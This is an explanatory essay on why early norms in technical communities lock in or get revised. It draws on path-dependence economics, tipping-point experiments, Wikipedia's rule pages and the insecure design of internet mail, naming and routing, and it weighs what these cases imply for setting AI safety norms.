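# How Early Norms in Technical Communities Lock In, When They Are Later Revised, and What This Implies for AI Safety

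## What founding norms, lock-in and revision are

A founding norm is a rule or shared expectation, written or unwritten, that a technical community adopts for itself while its field is young. The engineers who built the internet and the biologists who first spliced genes both set norms of this kind. Communities usually adopt them before anyone can say who will use the technology or for what. Some founding norms have outlasted most of the people who set them, while others have been rewritten within a few years. Economists and political scientists study both outcomes, often as examples of path dependence, which means that a present outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small or accidental ones. The subject now has practical importance because companies, researchers and governments are writing the first safety norms for artificial intelligence (AI) without knowing which ones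 they will be able to change later.

### Norms, and what happens to people who depart from them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes norms as concerning actions that people control and resting on shared expectations about what people should or should not do. Regular behaviour alone does not make a norm. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, for example, and would continue if their neighbours stopped. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, a person follows a norm on condition that she expects enough others to follow it and believes that enough others expect her to follow it too.

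A convention is something people follow because others follow it. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls it arguably still the received view. Suppose two people want to have dinner together and do not care which of two restaurants they choose. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet and 0 if they do not. Either restaurant solves the problem, and once they have settled on one, neither gains by going to the other alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis called a regularity a convention when everyone follows it, everyone expects the rest to, everyone prefers general conformity so long as nearly all conform, and some other regularity would have worked in the same way. People do not need the threat of punishment to keep to a convention such as driving on one side of the road, because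 they would lose by departing from it alone.

Other norms require people to act against their immediate interest. A person may gain by cheating when everyone else cooperates, so expecting others to comply is not enough to keep someone honest. Bicchieri argues that an established norm changes what people want, so that someone who believes others will cooperate and expect cooperation in return no longer prefers to cheat them. But universal cheating is also stable, so such a norm can collapse when people stop trusting one another. Conventions have the opposite weakness, since they can survive even when everyone would prefer a different one.

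In *People Don't Talk in Institutional Statements*, Watkins and Westphal (2015) use a scale of consequences from automatic (the crash) through emotional (shame, or a colleague's anger) to tangible (a fine). Technical communities use consequences from the whole scale, and their norms are often one of three more formal types.

A technical standard is a published specification. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that develops internet standards, uses the term to mean "this is the description of how to do it" (Alvestrand, 2004, *A Mission Statement for the IETF*), and does not try to mandate or police use. An engineer who ignores a standard breaks no law, but her product may be unable to communicate with anyone else's. Trade law also treats conformity with standards as voluntary, whereas technical regulations are mandatory (Jean Monnet Program, 2025). But a standard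 that everyone else has adopted works as a convention, and abandoning it unilaterally may be ruinous.

A software licence relies on a property right, the copyright a programmer owns in her program. The licence gives others permission to copy the program on stated terms. Someone who breaks the terms typically loses that permission, and the owner can then sue for infringement.

A funding condition enforces a norm by making money depend on compliance. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, attaches safety rules for work with recombinant DNA (DNA that joins segments from different organisms) to its grants. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (January 2026) describes compliance as mandatory for every institution that receives NIH money for such research. The university also tells its researchers that, despite the name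 "guidelines", the rules are a term and condition of the grant. Under NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, a part of its grants policy, a breach can lead NIH to suspend or end an award, or to require prior approval of the institution's projects. NIH's *Public Health Security* also applies the rules to projects that NIH does not fund, if they take place at an institution with NIH support for this kind of research. The condition does not cover a company without such support.

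### Four parts that can change separately

Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions*, broke rules into components: who, must or may, what, under which conditions, and "or else". In their terms a rule has all five and a norm lacks the "or else". The wider sense of "norm", which takes in both, suits technical communities better, because the same requirement often acquires or loses its "or else" over time. For following a norm across decades a coarser division is enough, with one addition. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, point out that institutions rest on assumptions which often stay implicit, and that a shift in those shared understandings can change how a rule works while its text stays put. That gives four parts:

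- what the norm requires, including whether people must, may or must not do it;
- its scope, meaning the people, activities and risks that it covers;
- its enforcement, meaning what follows for someone who departs from it, and who sees to that;
- its premises, the factual assumptions whose failure gives a reason to revise it.

A hypothetical federation of model-rocket clubs adopts the rule "A second person checks every motor before launch" in its first year. Members build their own motors, which sometimes explode, and anyone who skips the check is scolded. Thirty years later the wording is unchanged, but the original reason for the rule is gone because flyers now buy factory motors that hardly ever fail. The federation has also redefined "motor" in its glossary to mean only the largest class, so the rule no longer covers nine launches in ten. For the remaining tenth, an insurer refuses to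 cover any club that cannot produce a signed log of checks. Someone who read only the rule would think the norm had not changed since the founding, even though most flyers now never encounter it and a few cannot avoid it.

Real institutions can also keep some parts while changing others. Mahoney and Thelen open with the British House of Lords, which the early Labour Party wanted to abolish. Parliament kept the chamber but cut its powers in 1911, added life peers in 1958 and later removed most of the hereditary peers. Whether the House of Lords persisted depends on which part one looks at.

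### Telling lock-in from mere persistence

A norm is locked in when it persists even though many of the people under it would prefer another, because changing it would take too much money or effort or be too hard to coordinate. An old norm is not necessarily locked in. Surgeons, for example, have washed their hands for well over a century because it prevents infections.

Writers on path dependence have not always kept these things apart. *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence* complains that the term sometimes means only that the past matters and sometimes means that change is next to impossible. The most useful sorting comes from two sceptics, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*, who distinguish three degrees and illustrate them with the contest between the VHS and Beta videotape formats:

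- First degree: an early choice lasts but does no harm. VHS and Beta were about equally good, and chance picked VHS.
- Second degree: the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. Beta's advantages appeared only after VHS had won.
- Third degree: a better arrangement exists, or existed, that people could have recognised and reached, and they did not reach it. Most buyers preferred Beta, say, but each was unaware that the others did too.

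These versions of the story are hypothetical, and Liebowitz and Margolis reject the claim that VHS was notably inferior. They regard the first two degrees as commonplace and the third as very hard to demonstrate. They also object that staying put is no mistake if the losses from switching would outweigh the gains. The objection is sound, but lock-in as defined here means being stuck, whether or not staying is a mistake. A community can be stuck with a choice that was sensible when its members made it but that they would not make again. So the second and third degrees can count as lock-in, but harmless first-degree persistence does not. The difference between the second and third degrees still matters for policy. In the second, nobody could have known at the outset which option was better, so more care then would not have helped, but easier ways to change course later would have. In the third,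 people knew but lacked a way to switch together.

A claim of lock-in therefore needs evidence that many of the people under the norm want something else, and that the difficulty of switching or coordinating stops them. Complaints are weak evidence that people want something else, since people also complain about rules they would vote to keep. The choices of newcomers with nothing invested in the rule are better evidence. If they choose the old rule even where they don't need to match anyone, it is probably a good rule. Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, meets both requirements for lock-in. According to *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, new railways nearly always took the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers favoured another, and existing lines were reluctant to convert unless their neighbours did too.

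The obstacle can also be ignorance of what other people think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Such a norm may look solid even though it has very little support.

### Kinds of revision

Revision is a change in what a norm requires, whom it covers or how it is enforced, which the community then follows in practice. The last clause matters. A committee that publishes a new standard which nobody installs has revised a document. Revisions come in several kinds, and one episode may combine them:

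- Replacement: the old rule goes and a new one takes its place. Mahoney and Thelen call this displacement.
- Layering: people add a new rule or protocol on top of an old one that stays. Mahoney and Thelen's example is a school system that adds vouchers and leaves everything else intact. Challengers often settle for this when they cannot remove the original.
- Relaxation: the norm demands less, or the penalty shrinks.
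- Tightening: the norm demands more, or the penalty grows.
- Change of scope: the requirement stays and applies to more people, activities or risks, or to fewer.

Mahoney and Thelen describe two further processes in which the words of a rule do not change. In drift, circumstances change and the rule has a new effect. Japan's governing party kept its hold on power partly by not redrawing electoral districts as voters moved to the cities. Drift is not revision, since nobody has altered the rule, though it often means that a premise has failed. In conversion, people put the same words to a new use. The US Congress created a deliberately weak commission on equal employment in 1964, and officials, civil rights groups and courts then used it to build strong affirmative action policy. Conversion counts as revision because practice changes, and in this case the revision was a tightening.

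### Four communities

The internet's engineers began as a small circle of researchers with US military funding. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, dates the internet's beginning to 1974, when Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn published the details of a protocol for joining separate networks. The engineers circulated proposals in open memos called Requests for Comments, and from 1986 they met as the IETF, which, as ten Oever and Moriarty note, has no members, dues or board. They made decisions based on rough consensus and whether the code ran. Under their protocols for mail (1982), names (1983) and routing between networks (1989), a machine was generally expected to accept what other machines sent it without proof of their identity. Hardly anyone thought to write this expectation down.

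Free software had a more deliberate start. Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced a project in 1983 to write an operating system that anyone could use, study, change and share. In 1989 he published the GNU General Public License, which grants those freedoms on the condition that anyone who distributes a modified version passes them on. Universities were already releasing code under shorter licences with almost no conditions. In 1998 a group that preferred the name "open source" founded the Open Source Initiative and adopted a definition of the term. Under that definition, a licence may not discriminate against any person or field of use.

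Molecular biologists learned in the early 1970s to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared they might create a microbe that could cause cancer. In 1974 a committee of scientists asked colleagues worldwide to hold off on certain experiments. About 140 people, mostly scientists but also lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that the work should go on under restrictions, with stricter containment for experiments that looked more dangerous. In 1976 NIH turned this agreement into guidelines for the researchers it funded.

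The fourth community consists of people who find security flaws in software and the companies that have to fix them. During the 1990s they argued over whether a finder should tell only the company, which might then do nothing, or publish at once, which would also inform attackers. Around 2000 they began to settle on a compromise in which the finder tells the company privately, gives it a fixed time, then publishes whether or not it has a fix. The CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for such reports, set the period at 45 days in 2000. Project Zero, a team that Google formed in 2014 to hunt for flaws, gave companies 90 days. These deadlines rested on reputation and the finder's ability to publish, not on any contract or statute.

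### The question for AI

People already use cases like these to argue about AI. Vermeer records that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, and that others had called for a pause like the one in genetic engineering. He also describes the Collingridge dilemma, which any such proposal faces. A new technology is easy to change, but its effects are hard to foresee, and by the time they are clear, the technology is hard to change.

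The four histories could favour setting AI safety norms early, setting them late, or setting them early with an amendment procedure. An amendment procedure is a method of revision that people agree in advance, such as a standing committee, a scheduled review or a clause that lets later versions of a text apply. If early norms mostly locked in and mostly rested on premises that failed, that favours waiting. If communities that waited then faced a heavy retrofit cost, meaning the cost of imposing a rule on systems that already exist, that favours starting early. The case for the third option needs examples of early norms that people later changed, along with signs that the amendment procedure caused the change and that the norm would have been harder to change without one.

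## Why early choices persist

Economists explain lock-in mainly by increasing returns, which means that some choices become more attractive as more people make them. An email system, for example, is more useful to its next user if a million people already have it than if ten do. A small early lead can therefore become permanent, even if the leading option is worse.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

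The economist Brian Arthur worked out the mechanism in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, four leading journals rejected it over six years before it came out as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, do the same job. People arrive one at a time, in random order, to replace worn-out equipment. Each picks the technology that is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology also becomes more valuable as more people choose it.

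Suppose that people who prefer technology B initially value it at 6 more than technology A, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. These people switch to A once it leads by more than 12 adopters, because its lead then adds more than 0.5 × 12 = 6 to its relative value.

Suppose those who prefer A are the mirror image. As long as neither technology leads by more than 12, everyone chooses the one they prefer, and the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails. Eventually, chance takes the lead to 13. Both types then choose the leader, which widens the gap further, so the other technology never gains another adopter. Reaching a lead of 13 takes 169 adoptions on average (13 squared, a standard result for coin tossing).

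Arthur drew four conclusions. First, the worse technology may win. Second, an observer who knows everyone's preferences still can't predict the winner, though preferences do affect the odds. If the people who prefer A valued it only 3 more than B, they would choose B once it led by more than 6, and A would win only 35% of the time. Third, chance events at the start, such as who arrives first, settle the outcome and never average out. Fourth, small subsidies eventually stop working. When A leads by 40, someone who prefers B still gains 0.5 × 40 − 6 = 14 more from A, so a subsidy to B of less than 14 changes nobody's choice. At a lead of 100, the subsidy would have to be at least 44.

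This lock-in requires increasing returns. If earlier adopters don't make a technology more valuable to later ones, the two technologies each end up with about half the market, regardless of the order in which adopters arrive. Both technologies can also survive if the benefits of adoption level off early enough.

Arthur's model leaves out people who wait, or who choose based on what they think others will do later. He suspected that such expectations would make matters worse for standards, since a belief about which standard will win can come true just because people hold it. He also thought that the most common case in practice was simpler than his model. People adopt a technology because it suits current conditions, and by the time those conditions change, users and equipment have adapted to the technology. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British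 railways. Founding norms resemble this case more than a run of coin tosses, because communities usually had reasons for adopting them.

### When a member will leave a convention

Arthur's adopters choose once, whereas members of a technical community can change their minds. Suppose that they deal with one another in random pairs. Two members who both follow the old norm get *a* each, two who both follow the new one get *b*, and a mismatched pair gets nothing. Switching costs *c*. If a share *x* of the community has already moved to the new norm, then on average

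- a member who stays gets *a*(1 − *x*);
- a member who switches gets *bx* − *c*.

Switching pays when *bx* − *c* > *a*(1 − *x*). Collecting the terms in *x* gives *x*(*a* + *b*) > *a* + *c*, so a member switches when

*x* > (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b*).

Suppose *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, so everyone agrees the new norm is twice as good. The switching cost *c* represents the installed base, which is the equipment, software, contracts and habits people have built around the old norm. If *c* = 0, a member switches once a third of the others have. If *c* = 1, the threshold rises to two thirds, and if *c* = 2, nobody switches however many others have. Newcomers have no installed base, so their threshold stays at one third.

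A community can have a high threshold for switching without losing anything by staying put. At *c* = 1, members who all moved together would get 2 − 1 = 1 each, the same as before. The objection of Liebowitz and Margolis holds here, because the cost of switching cancels the gain. At *c* = 0.5, they would get 1.5 each, but no member moves until half of the others have, so the community stays stuck at the lower payoff of 1.

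By the same arithmetic, layering is often easier than replacement, because a member who can follow both norms matches everybody. If adding the new norm lowers a member's payoff by 0.5, it is worthwhile when 2*x* > 0.5, that is, once more than a quarter of the community has the new norm. If members have to give up the old norm and switching lowers their payoff by the same amount, the threshold is a half. The drawback of layering is that the old norm stays in use.

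The economic historian Paul David thought that conventions and institutions were especially likely to persist. One reason he gives in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (1994) is that a shared history lets people form matching expectations, so they can coordinate without anyone directing them. Another is that the codes people learn to work together are like long-lived machinery. In the formula above, expectations govern what a member believes about *x*, and learned codes are part of *c*.

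### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

David is better known for a 1985 article that made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes had arranged the letters to keep his machine's typebars from jamming, and Remington began producing the machine commercially in late 1873. The Library of Congress (2023) credits the Remington's popularity with spreading the layout, which early typing manuals then taught. In 1936 August Dvorak and William Dealey patented a rival layout designed for efficiency, but hardly anyone adopted it. David's explanation is that people didn't train on Dvorak's keyboard because the machines were hard to find, and the lack of trained typists kept the machines scarce.

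*Path Dependence* lists the three conditions that David thought responsible for QWERTY's persistence: the parts of the system (the machines and the typists' skills) had to fit together, costs fell as more people used the same layout, and the investment in training was hard to reverse. David also repeated a claim from a US Navy experiment that retraining a typist on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days. If that were true, employers all over the world were passing up an easy gain.

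Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that they could find virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. They later wrote in *Typing Errors* (1996), their article in *Reason* magazine, that several libraries and archives had no copy of the Navy study, and that they finally found one with a group of Dvorak enthusiasts in Vermont. In the study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard for 83 hours and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists had extra training on QWERTY and gained 28%.

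The comparison was unfair, however. The Navy's report measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test score to the last, but for the QWERTY group it used the average of the first four tests and the average of the last four, which raised the starting speed and lowered the final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the higher starting speed alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. The report also left out how the Navy had picked the QWERTY typists and whether their machines were newly overhauled, as the Dvorak machines were. According to Earle Strong, who ran a later government test, Dvorak conducted the Navy experiment himself and owned the keyboard's patent.

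Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that Dvorak's supporters accuse the two economists of being selective as well and leaving out facts about Strong. Perhaps they did, but that would not fix the flaws in the Navy study. David answered that path dependence is a property of a process in which early events keep their influence, and that the result need not be bad. That definition is fair, but it gives up the claim that had worried people, which was that the keyboard story had ended badly.

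Part of the disagreement is over how to count the cost of getting everyone to move together. Liebowitz and Margolis treat it like any other cost. If it exceeds the gain, no better arrangement was available and nobody made an error. On this view, their third degree of path dependence, the avoidable error, exists only where people pass up an attainable gain, so it is not surprising that cases are hard to find.

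Their more interesting argument is about who would collect that gain. Liebowitz and Margolis took an example from Arthur in which the first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, although B becomes better once enough people use it. In Arthur's version, everyone chooses A. But suppose that A and B are towns, each with a single landowner, and that 100 firms will eventually settle. Then B should win, because its owner could spend up to 2,090 on attracting early firms and recover it from later rents, while A's owner could spend only 1,450.

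Norms seldom have an owner who can profit from promoting an alternative. Nobody can buy the alternative to an unwritten expectation, pay people to adopt it, and later charge them for using it. In an encyclopedia entry, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) find no empirical support for claims of inferior lock-in in private markets, but concede that less is known outside them. Their case against QWERTY as an example of inferior lock-in is strong, but it doesn't carry over to norms.

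Early norm-setting can matter even without a third-degree case. The first degree is harmless because the founders chose among equally good rules, but in the second, their successors are harmed by a sensible choice that turned out badly and is hard to undo. Those founders could not have foreseen the better rule, but they could have known that their foresight was poor. If they could have added an easy way to amend the rule and did not, that omission may itself be a third-degree error.

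### Experiments on overturning a norm

It is hard to tell from history how many dissenters it takes to change a norm, because nobody can rerun events with a few more of them. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested this with 194 people recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members were paired at random, and both people in a pair saw a picture of the same face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Although they couldn't see what other pairs did, every group soon settled on one name.

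The researchers then planted confederates who always used a new name. In the five groups where confederates were less than 25% of the total, an average of only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, where confederates were 25% to 31% of the total, 72% to 100% of the ordinary participants adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

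The formula above gives a threshold of one half here, since both names paid the same and switching carried no penalty. A committed minority of one quarter was enough because participants based their choices on what their last dozen or so partners had done. When a quarter of the group are confederates, some people will by chance meet mostly confederates for a while. Those people switch, and their later partners then see the new name more often too. The committed group needed to start a change can therefore be smaller than the share that would persuade a typical member.

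In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied norms that had become harmful. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most of them of 20 people, who repeatedly met in pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and blue became the norm in every group. Then, at random moments, one person after another began to earn more from green, until everybody did. Partners who chose different colours each paid a penalty, which was larger for the one who had picked the rarer colour, so the first people to switch to green paid the most.

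If *b* is the extra income from one's preferred colour and *p* the largest possible penalty, the tipping threshold in this game is 0.5 − 0.5*b*/*p*. When the benefit is 40% of the penalty, for instance, blue should collapse once 30% have left it. The researchers also allowed for people who go first because they expect others to follow, and predicted that groups would change if the threshold was below 35% and stay stuck if it was much above. They ran six groups under each of nine conditions:

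| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster news of what others chose | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Information on preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
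| Reward for the earliest to change | 43% | 3 of 6 |

The prediction was right for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions. When participants could set the penalty themselves, they raised it over time, although lowering it would have made change cheaper. Andreoni and colleagues think they wanted to avoid the losses of a transition. People who had just lost heavily from a mismatch were especially likely to raise the penalty. Those who tried to start a change mostly lost money by doing so, even in groups where they succeeded.

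The poll is the most useful result for anyone who wants to change a norm. All participants knew how fast preferences were shifting, so they could work out that most people would soon prefer green. They stayed with blue anyway, because they couldn't tell whether others were about to switch. Polling everyone at the same moment seems to have given them reason to expect a switch, without changing anyone's payoff. Faster news of other people's choices did little, probably because it mostly showed that others were still choosing blue.

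These findings may apply only partly to engineers or biologists. Sessions in the second experiment lasted less than 75 minutes and paid $36.10 on average. Participants had no careers or reputations to protect, no equipment to replace, and no employer or insurer who required the old norm. The experimenters also fixed the payoffs, so nobody could dispute that green was better. In a profession, most of the argument is often about whether a safety rule prevents accidents at all, and some members sincerely believe that it does.

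The 25% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many reformers a profession needs, and Centola and colleagues don't expect it to be universal. When they simulated people biased towards the established convention, the minority had to be only slightly larger, but such a bias is weaker than the resistance created by a large installed base. Other features of professions make change easier than in the laboratory. Participants all had the same influence, whereas a profession may have a control point, an actor or place through which so much activity passes that a rule imposed there binds most members. A single large funder might have more effect on a norm than a quarter of the researchers. In the model from *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021), the same intervention can tip a population into the new behaviour, do little or provoke a backlash, depending on people's preferences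 and how burdensome the new behaviour is for them.

### Wikipedia's first rules

Wikipedia is a real community with a complete written record of its norms. Heaberlin and DeDeo (2016), in *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network*, collected 1,976 pages on which editors of the English edition set out, explain or argue about how to behave. To see which pages mattered, they measured each page's centrality, which is how likely a reader who followed links at random would be to land on it. Google's original method for ranking websites worked in a similar way.

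The ranking of Wikipedia's rule pages by centrality changed little between 2001 and 2015. The correlation between a page's centrality in those two years was 0.87, where 1 would mean that the relative positions had stayed the same. All of the twenty most central pages in 2015, including those on neutrality, verifiability and civility, existed by the end of 2006. Most dated from before 2004, when Wikipedia had less than 3% of the active editors it had at its March 2007 peak. A few hundred or thousand people thus wrote the rules that tens of thousands later worked under. Those twenty pages still took about five years to appear, and Baronchelli (2023), in *Shaping New Norms for AI*, argues that AI changes much faster than norms form.

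Early norms had a chance to become central that later ones lacked, but most did not become central. Many early pages never attracted much attention, and once Heaberlin and DeDeo controlled for the number of people who had edited a page, knowing its age barely helped predict its centrality.

This may not be lock-in. Heaberlin and DeDeo suggest that the first editors may have got the rules right, or that people who liked the rules joined. In either case, the norms would persist because editors want them. Their other suggestions are closer to lock-in. Editors who dislike a central norm may find reinterpreting it, which Mahoney and Thelen call conversion, easier than replacing it. Alternatively, the early editors may have kept control and preserved rules that suit people like themselves. For example, if the first editors were mostly students with flexible hours, they might have written norms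 that favour people who can answer criticism quickly and disadvantage people with jobs.

The link data can't distinguish between these explanations, because the data don't show which rules editors would choose today. They also show how central a page is, but not what rules it contains. Editors can rewrite a Wikipedia page without breaking the links to it, so a norm may have stayed central for fourteen years while its requirements changed. Wikipedia even replaced its copyright licence in 2009.

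## Why internet routing, naming and mail stayed insecure

The internet's designers ranked their goals, and security was not on the list. David Clark, their chief protocol architect for most of the 1980s, published the ranking in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988). The main aim was to connect existing networks. Beyond that, the internet had to do the following, in order of importance:

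1. keep working when parts of it fail;
2. support several types of service;
3. accommodate many kinds of network;
4. let different organisations manage their own parts;
5. be cost effective;
6. make it easy to attach a computer;
7. account for the resources that people use.

Clark warned that a different order of goals would have produced an entirely different network. Survival came first because the military might need the network in wartime. He thought a commercial design would have put accountability first. In a 2013 commentary, he found it odd that his original paper never used the word "security". Even its passage on failures did not suggest that someone might cause them on purpose. Around 2008, he listed requirements for a possible new internet and put security first.

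The fourth and sixth goals probably made later repairs harder, since nobody could order everyone to upgrade and anyone could join easily. California's 2025 expert report on AI policy draws a lesson about early design choices from this history, but the lesson depends on whether the designers had a better option at the time.

### What cryptography the designers could have used

People who worked on the early network dispute that everyone forgot about security. Kent (2013), in *politics and the ietf*, recalled that his employer, BBN, made an encryption device in the mid-1970s for ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, whose switches BBN had built. BBN later developed a system that worked with the internet's protocols. The historian Bradley Fidler, in Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019), says design work on encryption for a parallel defence network began in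 1973 and the system was running by 1976.

Little of this reached civilians. Kent's devices were boxes that sat between a computer and the network, which suited the military but not ordinary customers. Some of the cryptography was also secret. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet, worked on a classified secure version of it in the mid-1970s and could not tell his colleagues, according to remarks quoted in Slashdot's *TCP/IP Might Have Been Secure From the Start*. In 1983 the military moved its machines to a separate network, so the users who most wanted encryption left.

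The civilians who stayed assumed that their users were friendly and that the network was temporary, and both assumptions later failed. Alex McKenzie, who worked on ARPANET at BBN, told Xconomy that they believed they were building a prototype and that someone would later learn from its mistakes and build another network.

Public cryptography existed by 1977, when the US government published a cipher called DES. *Byte* magazine printed source code for it in April 1979, according to a mailing-list post signed Phil. But DES requires each pair of machines to share a secret key, which is awkward among thousands of machines run by strangers. Digital signatures avoid this problem because anyone with the public key can check a message signed with the matching private key. Researchers published a practical signature method in 1978, but it was slow on the computers of the time, and a US patent covered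 it from 1983 to 2000.

Export law was a further obstacle. *Nobody cared about security* (2018), a participant's account on DSHR's Blog, attributes most of the trouble to it. The US treated cryptographic software as a munition and required a licence to export it, or even to export software with hooks for adding cryptography. ARPANET had nodes in Norway and Britain from 1973, so a network with cryptography built in would in effect have been confined to the US. A deal in 1992 made it easier to export encryption with 40-bit keys, which everyone understood to be almost useless. The government began to relax the rules in 1996, and by 2000 a company could ship a single product with strong encryption worldwide.

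This explanation works better for secrecy than for proof of identity, which is what routing and naming mainly need, since routes and names are public anyway. The security researcher Steven Bellovin, in *The Evolution of IPsec*, says that exporters needed a licence for encryption but that the US did not restrict authentication technology. But DSHR's Blog quotes Jim Gettys, who helped write the X Window System, recalling that MIT's lawyers advised against including strong cryptography even for authentication. Both may be right, because Gettys wanted to add Kerberos, a login system built on DES, and anyone who received that code could have used the cipher to encrypt. A program that could only check signatures would probably have been easier to export, though an engineer in the 1980s could not have been sure of that.

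A design for secure routing was available by August 1988, when Clark's doctoral student Radia Perlman submitted her thesis, *Network Layer Protocols With Byzantine Robustness*, on networks in which some machines send false information. In her design (Perlman 1988), each machine signed its messages, and a few trusted machines distributed everyone's public keys. She concluded that this would be practical for networks of thousands of machines. It would also need more memory, bandwidth and manual upkeep, and every machine that forwarded a packet would have to check a signature.

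Perlman's method could not be used unchanged across the internet, because it relied on each machine broadcasting a list of its neighbours so that all the others could build the same map. Between rival organisations, routers pass on only the routes they have chosen. Perlman thought methods that share only finished calculations were less promising, because nobody can check the facts behind them. Others kept working on secure routing. *OSPF with Digital Signatures*, a 1997 specification for routing inside a single organisation, credits her and lists several further proposals, and *Efficient Security Mechanisms for The Border* proposed signatures for routing between organisations.

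The history of IPsec, a standard for encrypting internet traffic, gives some reason to doubt that an early secure design would have lasted. Bellovin recounts that its first version, in the mid-1990s, had no sequence numbers to stop an attacker from resending old packets, and that he himself had argued against including them. It also made integrity checks optional, which let attackers splice pieces of encrypted messages together, and the designers had to replace the encryption format. They had turned down a rival called SKIP largely because all its users would have had to agree permanently on the same mathematical parameters. Without some way to replace its cryptography, an internet secured in 1980 would have locked in a bad version.

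The three protocols differ in how avoidable their weakness was. The designers of mail (1982) and naming (1983) had no security tool that was cheap, public and exportable, so both are close to the second degree of path dependence, where nobody could have known or done much better. By 1989, when engineers specified routing between organisations, researchers had described both the danger and a possible defence. Routing is therefore nearer to the third degree, although no finished alternative was available.

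### The Morris worm

The engineers also had a public warning. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. It exploited a debugging feature in sendmail, the most common mail software, and a bug in a program that looked up users. It also guessed passwords and spread between machines that let each other's users log in without a password. It sometimes installed itself on a machine that seemed to have a copy already, in case an administrator had faked an infection to keep it out. The copies piled up until computers slowed to a halt. The usual estimate is that it infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet.

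Institutions responded quickly to the Morris worm. Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency funded the CERT Coordination Center to help sites respond to attacks. A court convicted Morris in 1990 under a new computer crime law. The IETF created a Security Area, and Steve Crocker, its first director, recalls suggesting that every standard include a security section. *Security issues are not discussed in this memo* (Denny, 2026) quotes an exchange in which Brian Carpenter dates Crocker's appointment to about October 1989.

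The protocols hardly changed. Carpenter says that most of the new security sections were very weak for many years. From 1992, many consisted only of the sentence that gives the exchange its title. The community had added a procedure without much changing what engineers had to do. The community may also have drawn too narrow a lesson from the worm, because administrators could stop it by patching programs and choosing better passwords. Those fixes could not remove the expectation that networks would accept information from one another on trust.

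### How a false route spreads

In June 1989, seven months after the worm, *A Border Gateway Protocol (BGP)* (Lougheed and Rekhter, 1989) specified how networks tell each other which addresses they can reach. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, each with its own number. A network announces a block of addresses to its neighbours. In the revised version, *Border Gateway Protocol (BGP)* (Lougheed and Rekhter, 1990), a neighbour that prefers this route to its current one adds its own number to the front of the path and passes the announcement on, so it spreads from one network to the next.

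The 1989 design let a router authenticate its neighbour, though a code of zero switched this off. Routers also rejected malformed messages and paths that looped, but they could not check whether the network at the start of a path really held the addresses it claimed. Authentication doesn't solve this, because an authenticated neighbour may be passing on another network's false claim.

For some years, NSFNET, the government-funded network that carried most long-distance traffic in the US, partly made up for the weakness. It accepted from each regional network only the addresses that NSFNET's operators had listed for that network. NSFNET closed in 1995, and the commercial carriers that took over checked their customers' addresses unevenly.

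On 24 February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to carry out a government order to block YouTube inside Pakistan. YouTube was announcing a range of 1,024 addresses. Pakistan Telecom announced 256 of them as its own to discard the traffic. The announcement leaked to its carrier in Hong Kong, PCCW, which passed it on. Routers send each packet along the most specific route they have, so nearly all of them chose the route for the smaller range, and YouTube became unreachable for much of the world. After 80 minutes YouTube announced the same 256 addresses, and then two ranges of 128, to recover its traffic. PCCW cut off the false route a little over two hours after it appeared.

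### What signed records can check

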